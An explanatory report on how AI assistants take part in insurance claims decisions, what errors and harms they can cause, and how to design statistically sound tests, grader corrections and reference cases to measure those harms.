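# Testing AI Assistants for Harm in Insurance Claims and Other High-Stakes Decisions

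## How a language model takes part in a claims decision, and whom it can harm

An insurance claim is a request for payment under a policy, the contract by which an insurer promises to cover certain losses in exchange for a premium. To decide a claim, someone has to establish what happened, work out what the policy covers, set an amount and tell the claimant (the person requesting payment) the decision and the reasons for it. Nearly all of this work is reading and writing, and since about 2023 insurers have been giving parts of it to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that respond to written input with new text. In this report, an assistant is a system built on such a model that reads a case and produces a recommendation, a decision or a message about it. A reviewer is the employee who checks or signs off the assistant's output.

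Lenders, hospitals, employers and benefit agencies use assistants on their own files. Health insurers use them for prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before a treatment for the plan to pay for it. Much of the evidence about harm comes from prior authorization, but the mechanics are easier to see in a small household claim.

### One claim, from first report to appeal

*When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the German insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle food-spoilage claims under A$500. Its illustrative customer, Laura, loses food worth A$250 when a storm cuts the power to her house in Adelaide for 20 hours. Nemo consists of seven "agents", programs that each carry out one task and pass on the result, and a person makes the payment decision at the end. Allianz reports an 80% cut in processing time but gives no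 error rates, so we have to infer what can go wrong from what each step does.

At intake, the assistant turns the claimant's own words into a record of the kind of loss, when it happened and how urgent it is. In Nemo, a planner agent starts the workflow from Laura's online form while a cyber agent oversees data security. For roadside breakdowns, Allianz has a multilingual voice assistant that puts urgent calls first. Mistakes at this stage are easy to make and awkward to correct later. If the record lists Laura's loss as a broken refrigerator, every later check concerns the wrong event, and she may get a request for a repairer's report she has no reason to have.

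The next task is extracting facts from documents. A motor claim illustrates this better than the spoiled food claim because it includes photographs, a repair estimate and perhaps two drivers' versions of the same collision. Allianz has used a language model on motor claims in Austria since 2024. Its Insurance Copilot gathers data from the claim and the contract, writes a summary for the claims handler, analyses images and compares the reported incident with the invoices. A misread digit in an invoice changes the payment. A misread date can matter far more, because a collision dated one day before the policy began is not covered at all. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong figures, because a reviewer can check a figure against the invoice, but nothing in the summary prompts anyone to look for a garage's note that was left out.

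The assistant then compares the facts with the policy. Nemo's coverage agent verifies that Laura's contract covers food spoilage in severe weather, and a weather agent looks for an event that matches her claim. A policy contains a general promise, exclusions that narrow it, exceptions that restore part of it, limits, and later amendments. Many insurers supply the relevant passages through retrieval, in which a search program finds text in the company's own documents and gives it to the model with the question. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's digest of a European survey, puts the share using retrieval at 38%. If the search returns an exclusion without its exception, or last year's wording, the model can reason correctly from that text and still reach a wrongful denial, which is a refusal or underpayment of something the policy entitles the claimant to.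 If the search misses an exclusion, the result can be a wrongful payment, which is one the policy does not support. The weather check can also fail, because a storm too local to appear in the weather records makes an honest claimant look dishonest.

These findings feed a recommendation to pay, refuse, ask for more documents or investigate. Nemo's fraud agent contributes at this stage. An honest claimant who is wrongly flagged for fraud often has to wait. *AI for Better Insurance* (Bratanova, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), a report by Australia's national science agency for the insurers' association, lists anxiety and delay during extra verification among the risks. It also lists wrong rejections where the training data are insufficient or biased.

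Nemo's payout agent calculates how much to pay. An assistant doing this might subtract the excess (the part of a loss that the claimant bears) twice, or deduct for wear where the policy promises a new item. Claimants are much less likely to notice an underpayment, such as A$180 instead of A$250, than a refusal, because they still receive some money.

Nemo's audit agent summarizes all the agents' decisions for an employee, who decides on payment. Allianz says the process takes under five minutes from filing to this final review. Unless the reviewer opens the underlying file, they are judging the system's work from the system's own summary, and a hurried reviewer may just agree with it.

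The assistant may draft the letter or email that tells the claimant the outcome. Insurance Copilot also drafts emails to experts and other parties to a claim, and these can disclose personal information that the recipient doesn't need. For example, an email asking a garage about a bumper should not mention the driver's back injury. In a refusal, the problem is usually the reason given. A sentence such as "your loss does not meet the terms of your cover" could appear in any refusal, so it gives the claimant nothing specific to dispute.

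A claimant who disputes the decision goes first to the insurer and then, in Australia, to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. If the person hearing the appeal works from the summary that caused the original error, they will probably repeat it. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, partly because they struggle to understand the letters. Yet in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people, nearly 82% of appeals against prior authorization denials succeeded at least in part. People presumably appeal the denials they expect to overturn, so 82% is not the error rate for denials in general.

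### How much the assistant decides

Insurers delegate different amounts of a claims decision to the model. US state regulators, who work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), defined three levels when they surveyed health insurers for the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. In "support", the model provides information but doesn't suggest a decision. In "augmentation", it suggests an answer to a person who decides. In "automation", the model decides and nobody intervenes. Plainer names for these are summary, recommendation and automatic decision.

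Even an assistant that only summarises a claim may cause harm. Mello and colleagues worry that an assistant that assembles the evidence also gives medical reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. They would have insurers attest that, for complex requests, a professional assesses the case without an AI-curated summary and a recommendation to deny. Summaries are also hard to separate from recommendations in practice. A summary that opens with four discrepancies between the claim and the invoice is more or less a recommendation, whatever the insurer calls it. Insurance Copilot does both, summarising the file, flagging discrepancies and suggesting next steps, while the claims handler verifies the information and decides on coverage and payout.

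German pet insurance is the clearest published case of automatic decisions. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of those claims in 2025. Text-recognition software extracts the details of a vet's invoice, AI models check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy data, and uncertain cases go to staff.

It can be hard to tell how much an insurer delegates even to a single system. In its first account of Nemo, Allianz wrote that payout decisions are never automated. In its later article on pets and trust, it wrote that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, which could mean either that a person decides every claim or that the system pays the rest on its own. Anyone testing Nemo would need to know which, because in the second case no one reviews a wrongful payment or an underpayment before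 the claimant receives it.

Insurers are much more willing to automate approvals than denials. Of the 76 companies selling individual health cover in the NAIC survey, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and nine were doing so for denial. One company described a model that either approves a request or sends it to a person. This design prevents automatic denials, but if the model fails to recognise a valid request, the patient must wait for a reviewer, who may well know that the model did not approve it.

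Of 84 insurers asked what share of their algorithms ran with no human intervention, 54 answered zero and another 21 answered 5%. These figures are only partly reassuring because they count algorithms, and one automated algorithm can decide many claims. One respondent complained about this, asking whether the regulators meant "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?"

### Fixed rules, scoring models and language models

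Insurers were automating claims work long before language models existed. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that health insurers have long used decision trees to generate approvals. A fixed rule of this kind might pay a claim if it is under A$500, the policy covers food spoilage and the outage lasted more than 12 hours. Anyone can inspect the rule, and the same inputs always give the same answer. A scoring model is a statistical formula fitted to past claims. It takes a set list of fields, such as the amount, the age of the policy and the number of earlier claims, and returns a number, such as a probability of fraud. The insurer picks a threshold, and somebody investigates the claims that score above it.

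A rule can be open to inspection and still be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and involved no language model, was meant to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. Consider someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and properly drew benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person appears to have undeclared income in the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing. Unless they could produce old payslips, they were issued a debt. The software worked as its designers intended, but it applied the same faulty assumption to hundreds of thousands of people and harmed those with irregular work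 most. Bratanova and colleagues attribute the failure to insufficient oversight, transparency and adaptability.

Because a language model has no set list of inputs, it can take a claim file as it comes, including a claimant's rambling account of what happened, and it can write out reasons for its answer. Allianz says Insurance Copilot differs from hardcoded systems in that it selects its own tools for each query. This flexibility makes language models attractive, but it also leads to failures that a rule cannot have. The model may state something that appears nowhere in the file, called a hallucination. Details that should not matter, such as a name or clumsy spelling, may affect its answer. It may also answer differently when the same story is worded differently, and the reasons it writes, however fluent, need not be what produced the result.

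A tester can read a rule line by line and vary a scoring model's fields one at a time, but with a language model the tester has little choice but to run many cases and check the outputs. A language model's flexibility also doesn't protect against the Robodebt pattern. If a claims handler misreads an exclusion, the error affects that handler's caseload, while a model that makes the same error can repeat it for every claimant whose policy contains the clause. Mello and colleagues describe a related problem in systems trained on an insurer's past decisions, which repeat old mistakes because past denials are treated as correct answers.

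### Errors and harms

An error is a wrong output, and a harm is something that happens to a person. Either can occur without the other, more often than accuracy figures suggest. A misread invoice number that no later step uses harms nobody, and neither does a wrong recommendation that the reviewer catches. A correct decision can still harm a claimant if the insurer refuses the claim and leaves them unable to tell why, or pays the right amount two months late.

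The same error also harms some people more than others. Suppose two drivers each wait three weeks because an assistant wrongly advised against a A$4,000 repair. One has a second car, but the other needs the car to reach an hourly job and loses the shifts, then perhaps the job. The insurer would record the same mistake in both cases. Financial losses alone can vary enormously at the same error rate. If 20 of 1,000 claims are wrongly denied, the claimants lose A$1,000 in total if each denial concerns A$50 of food, and A$600,000 if each concerns a A$30,000 house repair.

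Wrongful denial is the harm that has drawn the most attention. KFF points out that even purely administrative uses of AI can lead to it if the input data are wrong or incomplete. Patients have brought class actions over algorithmic denials, the best known against UnitedHealth. Wrongful payment also does harm, because other policyholders fund it through their premiums and the insurer may demand the money back from a claimant who has already spent it. Insurers have a commercial reason to look harder for wrongful payments than for underpayments. Allianz describes Insurance Copilot as a way to ensure that customers get the full value of their cover, but it bases its estimate of the business case on productivity and "reduced overpaying".

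Claims systems delay some people more than others. Allianz reports that claims under A$500 now take less than a day instead of about seven. This helps people whose claims go straight through, but those whose claims the system sends for further checks have to wait. If certain kinds of people are sent for checks more often without good reason, the delay is also unequal treatment, even if nobody intended it. KFF describes a study of algorithms that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate their medical need. Less had been spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithms greatly underestimated how much care they needed.

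Leakage is the disclosure of personal information to someone who should not receive it in that setting. A test of whether decisions are correct will not detect leakage, because the disclosed information can be accurate. Claims files contain a lot of personal information, and the legal protection for it has gaps. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds health plans, providers and clearinghouses, but KFF notes that it does not bind the technology companies that may also handle the data. A letter without a usable reason causes a different harm, because it leaves the claimant with no means of correcting any other errors.

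### How far insurers have gone

The most quoted figures come from the NAIC survey, which 16 states sent out in October 2024. Of the 93 health insurers that answered, most of them large, 84% were using AI somewhere in their operations. Citing the survey, Mello and colleagues write that 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for claims adjudication, the decision on whether and how much to pay after care.

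Those two percentages probably overstate actual use at the time. Both match the survey's own counts exactly if the insurers that expected to deploy AI within a year are added to those already using it. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, written for the regulators, gives a different pair of percentages, which match the counts if insurers with no use or plans in the area are excluded.

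| Way of counting | Prior authorization | Claims adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| In production, out of all insurers | 18 of 93 (19%) | 31 of 93 (33%) |
| In production or expected within a year, out of all insurers | 34 of 93 (37%) | 41 of 93 (44%) |
| In production, out of insurers with any use or plans | 18 of 62 (29%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

None of these figures covers language models alone. The regulators' definition of AI included generalized linear models, a statistical technique that insurers have used for decades. Humphreys compares the health result with earlier surveys of other types of insurance. In health, 92% of insurers used, planned to use or were exploring AI, compared with 88% in motor, 70% in home and 58% in life, though the motor and home surveys excluded the simpler models. NAIC found that claims were the most common use of AI among 194 home insurers, at 54%.

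EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI, which includes language models. Nearly two-thirds were using it, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the reported uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports or drafting emails. The risk insurers named most often was hallucination. Of 957 reported uses, DLA Piper counts only 84 systems that act with some independence, mostly in early development, with wider adoption in claims expected in three to five years.

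At Allianz, Insurance Copilot has moved from motor to property claims, and a team is extending it to other countries, including in Asia. The tool still has trouble with scanned documents in health claims. The company is also exploring Nemo's design for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage assessments, where a mistake can cost a claimant much more than one in a food spoilage claim.

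## Choosing what to measure and how many cases to test

A tester has to define each harm as an event that either happens in a given case or doesn't, because "unfair treatment of claimants" can't be counted directly. Much of the judgement in a test goes into these definitions.

In a food-spoilage claim like Laura's, a wrongful denial harms the claimant. To measure this, the tester might count any recommended amount that falls more than A$10 short of the right one, which would capture underpayments as well as refusals of valid claims. To know the right amount, the tester needs reference cases, which are test cases that someone, usually a panel of independent experts, has already answered. Some outcomes are harder to classify, such as a request for a receipt that Laura's policy doesn't require, or a referral, where the assistant passes the claim to a person instead of deciding it. Counting every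 referral as a success would give a perfect score to an assistant that referred everything. A tester who waits for the results before deciding how to classify such outcomes can choose rules that produce almost any failure rate.

### Two procedures for planning the tests

*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides the work into identifying risks, testing for them and assessing the results. It covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs written to make the system break its rules). The developer lists what people will use the application for, checks which risks apply to each use, and ranks them by severity and likelihood. A high volume of output makes a risk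 more likely even when people check the output, because reviewers tire or come to trust the system too much.

In IMDA's worked example, a medical chatbot summarises patients' histories and advises on triage. Inaccuracy matters for both uses and bias matters for triage, while data leakage ranks lower because only staff use the chatbot. Insurers should rank leakage higher, because a tool like Allianz's Insurance Copilot drafts emails to people outside the company, even though only claims staff use it.

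IMDA tells developers to set the pass mark before testing, so that nobody moves it after seeing the results. For severe or irreversible harms, it recommends a hard gate, a limit that the application must meet whatever its average score. For other harms, developers can base the mark on human performance, a similar product or the previous version. At Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, an application passes by default if 95% of its responses are safe, but a single failure on something like harmful specialist advice triggers an investigation. Developers may revise a pass mark afterwards, in either direction, if they document the evidence. The comparison with human performance suits claims work, provided the insurer has its own handlers decide the same reference cases, because otherwise it would be guessing how well they perform.

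The result also depends on which parts of the system the tester runs. A test of the language model alone, with the right policy clause pasted into the prompt, cannot detect a search program that retrieves the wrong clause. IMDA therefore starts with output testing, which tests the whole application without examining its parts, and uses component testing to find the causes of failures. Component tests are worth running even when the outputs look right, because an application can reach a correct answer from irrelevant documents and may get a later case wrong. An insurer that wants to know what happens to claimants has to include the reviewers in the test too. Suppose the application recommends 40 wrongful denials and the reviewers catch 30 of them. Ten people are then harmed, but a comparison with another application should use all 40 wrongful recommendations.

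Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, starts from a similar list of risks but focuses more on changes to the software. The six categories are factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability under change, and adversarial misuse. Zhou matches each category to particular tests and to the part of the software most responsible: the guardrails that filter inputs and outputs, the layer that builds prompts and retrieves documents, or the surrounding application, including what the user sees. A new version goes live only if its test results are acceptable. Developers also keep a fixed set of their most valuable cases and rerun it whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. For high-risk uses, Zhou adds a silent trial, in which the assistant runs on real cases but its output affects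 no one.

Zhou sets no metrics or thresholds, and acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations. IMDA drew on a pilot with more than 30 companies, but also leaves each organisation to set its own pass mark. An insurer could therefore follow either procedure and still choose a pass mark that protects very few people.

### What each kind of error costs

Accuracy weights all errors equally. Suppose two assistants each get 950 of 1,000 test claims right. The first makes 40 wrongful denials and 10 wrongful payments, and the second makes 10 wrongful denials and 40 wrongful payments. If a wrongful denial counts five times as much as a wrongful payment, the first assistant's weighted error score is 40 × 5 + 10 = 210 and the second's is 10 × 5 + 40 = 90, where lower is better.

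The choice of five as the weight hardly matters here, because the second assistant does better at any weight above one. It matters when an assistant avoids a few wrongful denials but makes many more wrongful payments. For example, a third assistant might make only 5 wrongful denials but 80 wrongful payments. At a weight of five, it scores 105, which is worse than the second assistant's 90. At a weight of ten, it scores 130, which is better than the second assistant's 140, even though it gets 35 more claims wrong.

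The insurer has a conflict of interest in choosing the weight, because it loses money on wrongful payments, at least at first, while claimants are harmed by wrongful denials. IMDA advises that a metric should reflect what the organisation values, which doesn't resolve the conflict. In its hiring example, an employer decides whether missing a good candidate is worse than accepting a weak one, and the candidates have no say. It would be more defensible for people who aren't responsible for the claims budget to set the weight after consulting claimants' representatives, with a regulator perhaps fixing a minimum. Zhou's advice to separate the people who develop a system from those who validate it supports this. Whoever decides, the insurer should publish the two error counts separately, so that anyone who disagrees with the weight can apply another.

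How bad each kind of error is also affects how much evidence to demand before deployment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a regulator who thinks deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and who starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The test must then shift the odds towards "safe" by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 cases without a failure. If "unsafe" means 0.1% and "safe" is again half that, it takes 9,204.

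### How many cases a clean result needs

A test with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If an assistant wrongly denies a fraction *p* of valid claims, the chance of seeing no wrongful denials in *n* independent valid claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 claims, that chance is 4.9%, so finding no wrongful denials is barely enough to rule out a 1% rate at the usual 95% confidence.

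*RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on automatic graders, gives the upper limit on the true rate after *n* clean cases as 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is the accepted risk of being wrong. Ruling out a rate *p* therefore takes at least log α / log(1 − *p*) clean cases. With α set to 0.05, as it is here, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

| True failure rate | Clean cases needed to rule it out at 95% confidence | Chance that 300 cases show no failure |
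|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 97% |

An insurer that decides 200,000 valid claims a year and wrongly denies 0.1% of them would wrongly deny 200 claims a year, but a 300-case test would miss the problem about three times in four.

By this arithmetic, the commonly recommended tests are too small. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If 50 cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and with 200 cases it could be 1.5%. IMDA also estimates that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, which is far too few. Kaur calculates that a system with this failure rate would get through 10,000 cases without a failure 37% of the time, and that reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 cases.

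Only cases in which the harm could occur count towards these totals. If 180 of 300 test claims are valid, finding no wrongful denials supports 95% confidence that the wrongful denial rate is at most 1.7%, based on 180 cases rather than 300, because denying the other 120 would be correct. Testing for several harms requires more cases. An insurer that wants to be 95% confident about four harms together can divide the 5% risk of error equally among them, but it then needs 437 eligible cases for each harm, instead of 299, to support a 1% limit.

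Requiring zero failures can also reject a good assistant. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well within a 1% limit, would fail a 299-case test about a quarter of the time by chance. Allowing one failure cuts this to about 8%, but the test then needs 473 cases to support the same limit.

When failures do occur, the measured rate needs a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error with every score. For 50 errors in 1,000 claims, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured 5%, from 3.6% to 6.4%.

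Showing that a new version is better takes far more cases than putting an upper limit on one version's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Miller recommends running both versions on the same cases and analysing the differences case by case, so that an unusually hard claim affects both versions' scores. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the estimated difference if the two versions' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5.

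Very rare harms may not appear even in thousands of ordinary test cases. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand runs per model typically produced no failures, which gave an upper limit on the failure rate but no estimate of it. The ALE method makes failures more common by reversing the change that fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) made to the model's output probabilities. It then uses the failures that appear to estimate the original rate. An insurer that rents its model may not have the access this requires.

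A tester can also choose harder cases. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns where a model tends to fail and concentrates the sampling there. On school mathematics problems, failure rates measured this way differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate. In insurance, a tester might fill half of a 1,000-case test with claims involving exclusions that have exceptions, although these make up only 2% of real claims, and then weight the results by real frequency. If 20 of the 500 hard claims fail and none of the 500 ordinary ones do, the estimated overall failure rate is 4% of 2%, or 0.08%. This estimate depends on knowing where the failures are, because 500 ordinary claims without a failure rule out only rates above 0.6% for such claims, so the overall rate could still be well over half a percent.

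### Why variants of one claim are not separate cases

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Because reference cases take a lot of work to write, a tester may take 30 claims and make ten versions of each, with different names, dates and wording. If the assistant misreads the exclusion in one version, it will probably misread it in the other nine. The 300 results then provide as much information as somewhere between 30 and 300 independent ones.

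Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per claim and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results for versions of the same claim. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 results have an effective sample size of about 158. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 55. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of about 407. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

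Cases can be related even if they weren't made from the same original. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the design effect to several texts by one person, whose writing style may suit a model well or badly. Test claims that depend on the same policy clause may also be related.

The correction is harder when a test finds no failures, because the results then have no variation from which to estimate the correlation. The tester can assume an upper limit for the correlation, but Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula gives only a rough answer. The cautious choice is to count only the 30 original claims, in which case the result is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 9.5%. By similar reasoning, Kaur counts a whole session as one trial when an expert asks a system a hundred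 questions and adapts each to the last answer.

### When a second model does the grading

Simple software can compare a recommended payment with the reference amount, but it cannot easily judge whether a refusal letter gives the real reason. Testers often have a second language model grade such answers. IMDA warns that these graders can be inconsistent, can favour longer answers and can have the same weaknesses as the system they grade. It wants human experts to check a sample of the grades.

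Grader errors distort the measured failure rate predictably. Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters are faulty, a true failure rate of 5%, and the grader catches 90% of faulty letters but wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It flags 45 faulty letters and 47 or 48 sound ones. The reported failure rate is about 9.25%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it clears:

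true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%.

In practice the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of answers that both the experts and the grader have assessed, which adds uncertainty. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, calibrating on 100 faulty and 100 sound letters would give a corrected rate of 5% plus or minus about 5 points, which is nearly useless. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm rate, because most letters are sound. Their rule for dividing the calibration set would use about seven sound letters for every faulty one, narrowing the margin to about 4 points. But if the experts graded 200 randomly chosen letters themselves, the margin would be about 3 points.

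Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested seven grader models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Using the human labels directly was more precise than using them to correct any of the graders. Graders did better on an easier task, and their advantage is greatest when about half of the answers are failures. For rare harms, graders are more useful for finding failures than for measuring how often they occur. Experts could read the 90 or so flagged letters and a random sample of the cleared ones. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the same grader would flag about 5.1% of letters, almost all of them false alarms.

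The correction can also mislead an insurer that reuses a grader's error rates for a new assistant. Suppose the new version writes smoother letters, so the grader now catches only 70% of the faulty ones. If the true failure rate is still 5%, the grader reports 8.25%, and the old correction lowers this to 3.8%, making the assistant look better when it has not improved. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. On a set of biology questions, reusing one calibration for two models made the more accurate model look clearly less accurate.

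Fiedler summarises a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. This is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. In the biology test, one grader scored 0.53 on the first model's answers and 0.18 on the second's, so an insurer comparing two assistants needs expert labels for both. Asking the same grader several times does not replace those labels, because repeated gradings of one answer are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) discounts repeated gradings with the same design-effect formula, so five matching verdicts may provide little more information than one.

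## Testing for wrong coverage and payment decisions

A tester finds wrongful denials and wrongful payments by comparing the assistant's decisions with the answers to the reference cases. If those answers are poor, the test can miss the assistant's mistakes.

### Where the right answers come from

An insurer's archive holds thousands of old claims that could serve as test cases, but the decision recorded for each may differ from what the policy required.

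The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) measured that difference in 2022. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* uses random samples of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. Coding experts and physicians reviewed the files, and HHS OIG concluded that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests and 18% of the denied payment requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

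If a tester marks "deny" as the right answer for each of 1,000 such prior authorization denials, an assistant that applies Medicare's rules perfectly would approve 130 of them and score 87%. An assistant that copies all the insurers' mistakes would score 100%.

Many of the payment errors were slips, such as an overlooked document or an outdated claims system, but the prior authorization errors had more of a pattern. Some insurers applied their own clinical criteria, which went beyond Medicare's rules, and federal guidance left it unclear whether they could. Others called a file insufficient when the physicians found enough in it to support the treatment. Medicare pays these insurers mainly a fixed amount per member, and Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage OIG Report Finds Improper Denials* explains that this gives them a potential incentive to deny care. A tester can't rely on a larger archive of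 decisions to cancel out errors that lean one way.

There is less evidence on home and travel insurance, but their archives of past decisions don't look reliable either. Which?'s *Home and travel claims are insurers getting any better at paying claims* reports that UK insurers upheld more than half of the complaints they received over one half-year, meaning they admitted getting something wrong. Like the success rate of appeals, this figure is a poor guide to the error rate across all claims.

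Appeal rulings are a somewhat better source, because the person deciding has less at stake. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) takes its labels from historical appeal outcomes. It is meant for forecasting who will win an appeal, and it is less suited to testing claims decisions, because appeals cover only the denials that somebody contested, and hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment. Every tester should copy its practice of keeping only statements that someone could have known before submitting the appeal. If a file still contains an engineer's report from two months after the decision, the test is easier than the decision the claims handler had to make.

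For most purposes, a tester needs fresh judgments from experts. For Laura's food-spoilage claim, two experts from outside the insurer's claims department would each receive the policy and the file as it stood on the day of the decision, without the decision itself. Each would write down whether to pay, how much, and which clause decides the claim, and a third expert would resolve any differences. If the experts still disagree after discussion, the claim probably has no single right answer, and the tester might reasonably count a referral as correct.

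Real claim files contain a lot of personal information and rarely include enough of the unusual situations a tester wants, so researchers often write synthetic ones. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, started from artificial patient records and had a language model turn them into clinical notes. The model then wrote a master profile of each claim and used it to produce adjuster notes, phone transcripts and settlement documents with matching dates and injuries. Two clinicians scored how well a language model extracted 14 facts and assessments from the files. The average score was at least 4 out of 5 in every category, but the clinicians agreed with each other only moderately. Synthetic files give testers a known correct answer for facts such as the date of an accident, but not for assessments such as litigation risk, one of the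 14 items, which remain matters of opinion.

When the rules are precise enough, software can calculate the correct answers. *OpenExempt* (2026) does this for legal reasoning under US bankruptcy statutes, generating 9,765 tasks with solutions. The performance of 13 language models fell sharply only when the tasks required longer chains of reasoning or contained distracting statements. A tester who uses only short reference cases without distractions could easily miss this drop.

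### Building a claim from rules

Most insurance tests for language models have resembled exams. In *Design, Results and Industry Implications*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 14,430 questions. Over a third of the questions covered insurance theory, where the best model scored 88 out of 100. But a model can answer questions about exclusions correctly and still miss the one that applies to a particular claim.

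*InsClaimBench*, which researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities published in October 2026, tests coverage and payment decisions using 3,780 synthetic claim files for motor, property, critical illness and medical insurance. It follows each claim from individual rules to the amount payable.

Claims experts and language models first broke policy terms, laws and professional knowledge into "atomic" rules, each either true or false on the evidence. A clause about disclosure, for example, becomes separate questions: did the claimant answer truthfully, was an omission intentional or grossly negligent, did it affect the insurer's decision to offer cover, and did the insurer already know? The benchmark contains 86,656 rule judgments, or about 23 per claim.

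Fixed formulas written by the experts then combine the rules into three modules. "Contract and claim eligibility" covers whether the policy was in force and the claimant can claim under it. "Event and causation" covers what happened and why. "Coverage and exclusions" covers whether the policy pays for that kind of loss. A claim is payable only if it passes all three.

The published worked example, a medical claim, shows how much can depend on an exception. In its formulas, an exclusion blocks payment only under this condition:

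exclusion blocks payment = condition present AND linked to the loss AND exclusion legally valid AND NOT exception applies

The patient's treatment falls within the policy's waiting period, but the waiting period doesn't apply because of an exception for accidents. An exclusion would also rule out the claim, but another exception overrides it. The claim is therefore payable, though a careless reader would seem to find two reasons to refuse it.

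The amount comes next. The patient submits a bill for CNY 24,000, of which 2,000 is for expenses outside the policy and 10,000 has already come from another source. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 of what remains and all of the rest:

eligible expense = 24,000 − 2,000 − 10,000 = 12,000

benefit = 0.5 × 10,000 + 2,000 = 7,000

If only CNY 6,500 of the policy limit is left, the patient receives 6,500. An assistant that overlooked the other compensation would apply the formula to 22,000 and, if the limit allowed, pay 17,000, which is CNY 10,000 too much.

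Once the rules and formulas were in place, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote short scenarios that make each rule true or false and combined them into complete claim files. It also wrote variants of each file. Each variant changes the facts behind one rule to reverse that rule's answer and keeps unrelated facts the same. The benchmark contains 375 original files and 3,405 variants, grouped into families that each consist of an original and its variants.

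Four claims experts, in two pairs, then decided about a tenth of the families without seeing the reference answers. They matched the reference on 93.99% of rules, 96.79% of payout decisions and 96.32% of amounts. The first pair agreed with each other on 91.54% of judgments, and the second pair on 91.30%. Because most answers are "true", the first pair would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82 for the first pair and 0.81 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement.

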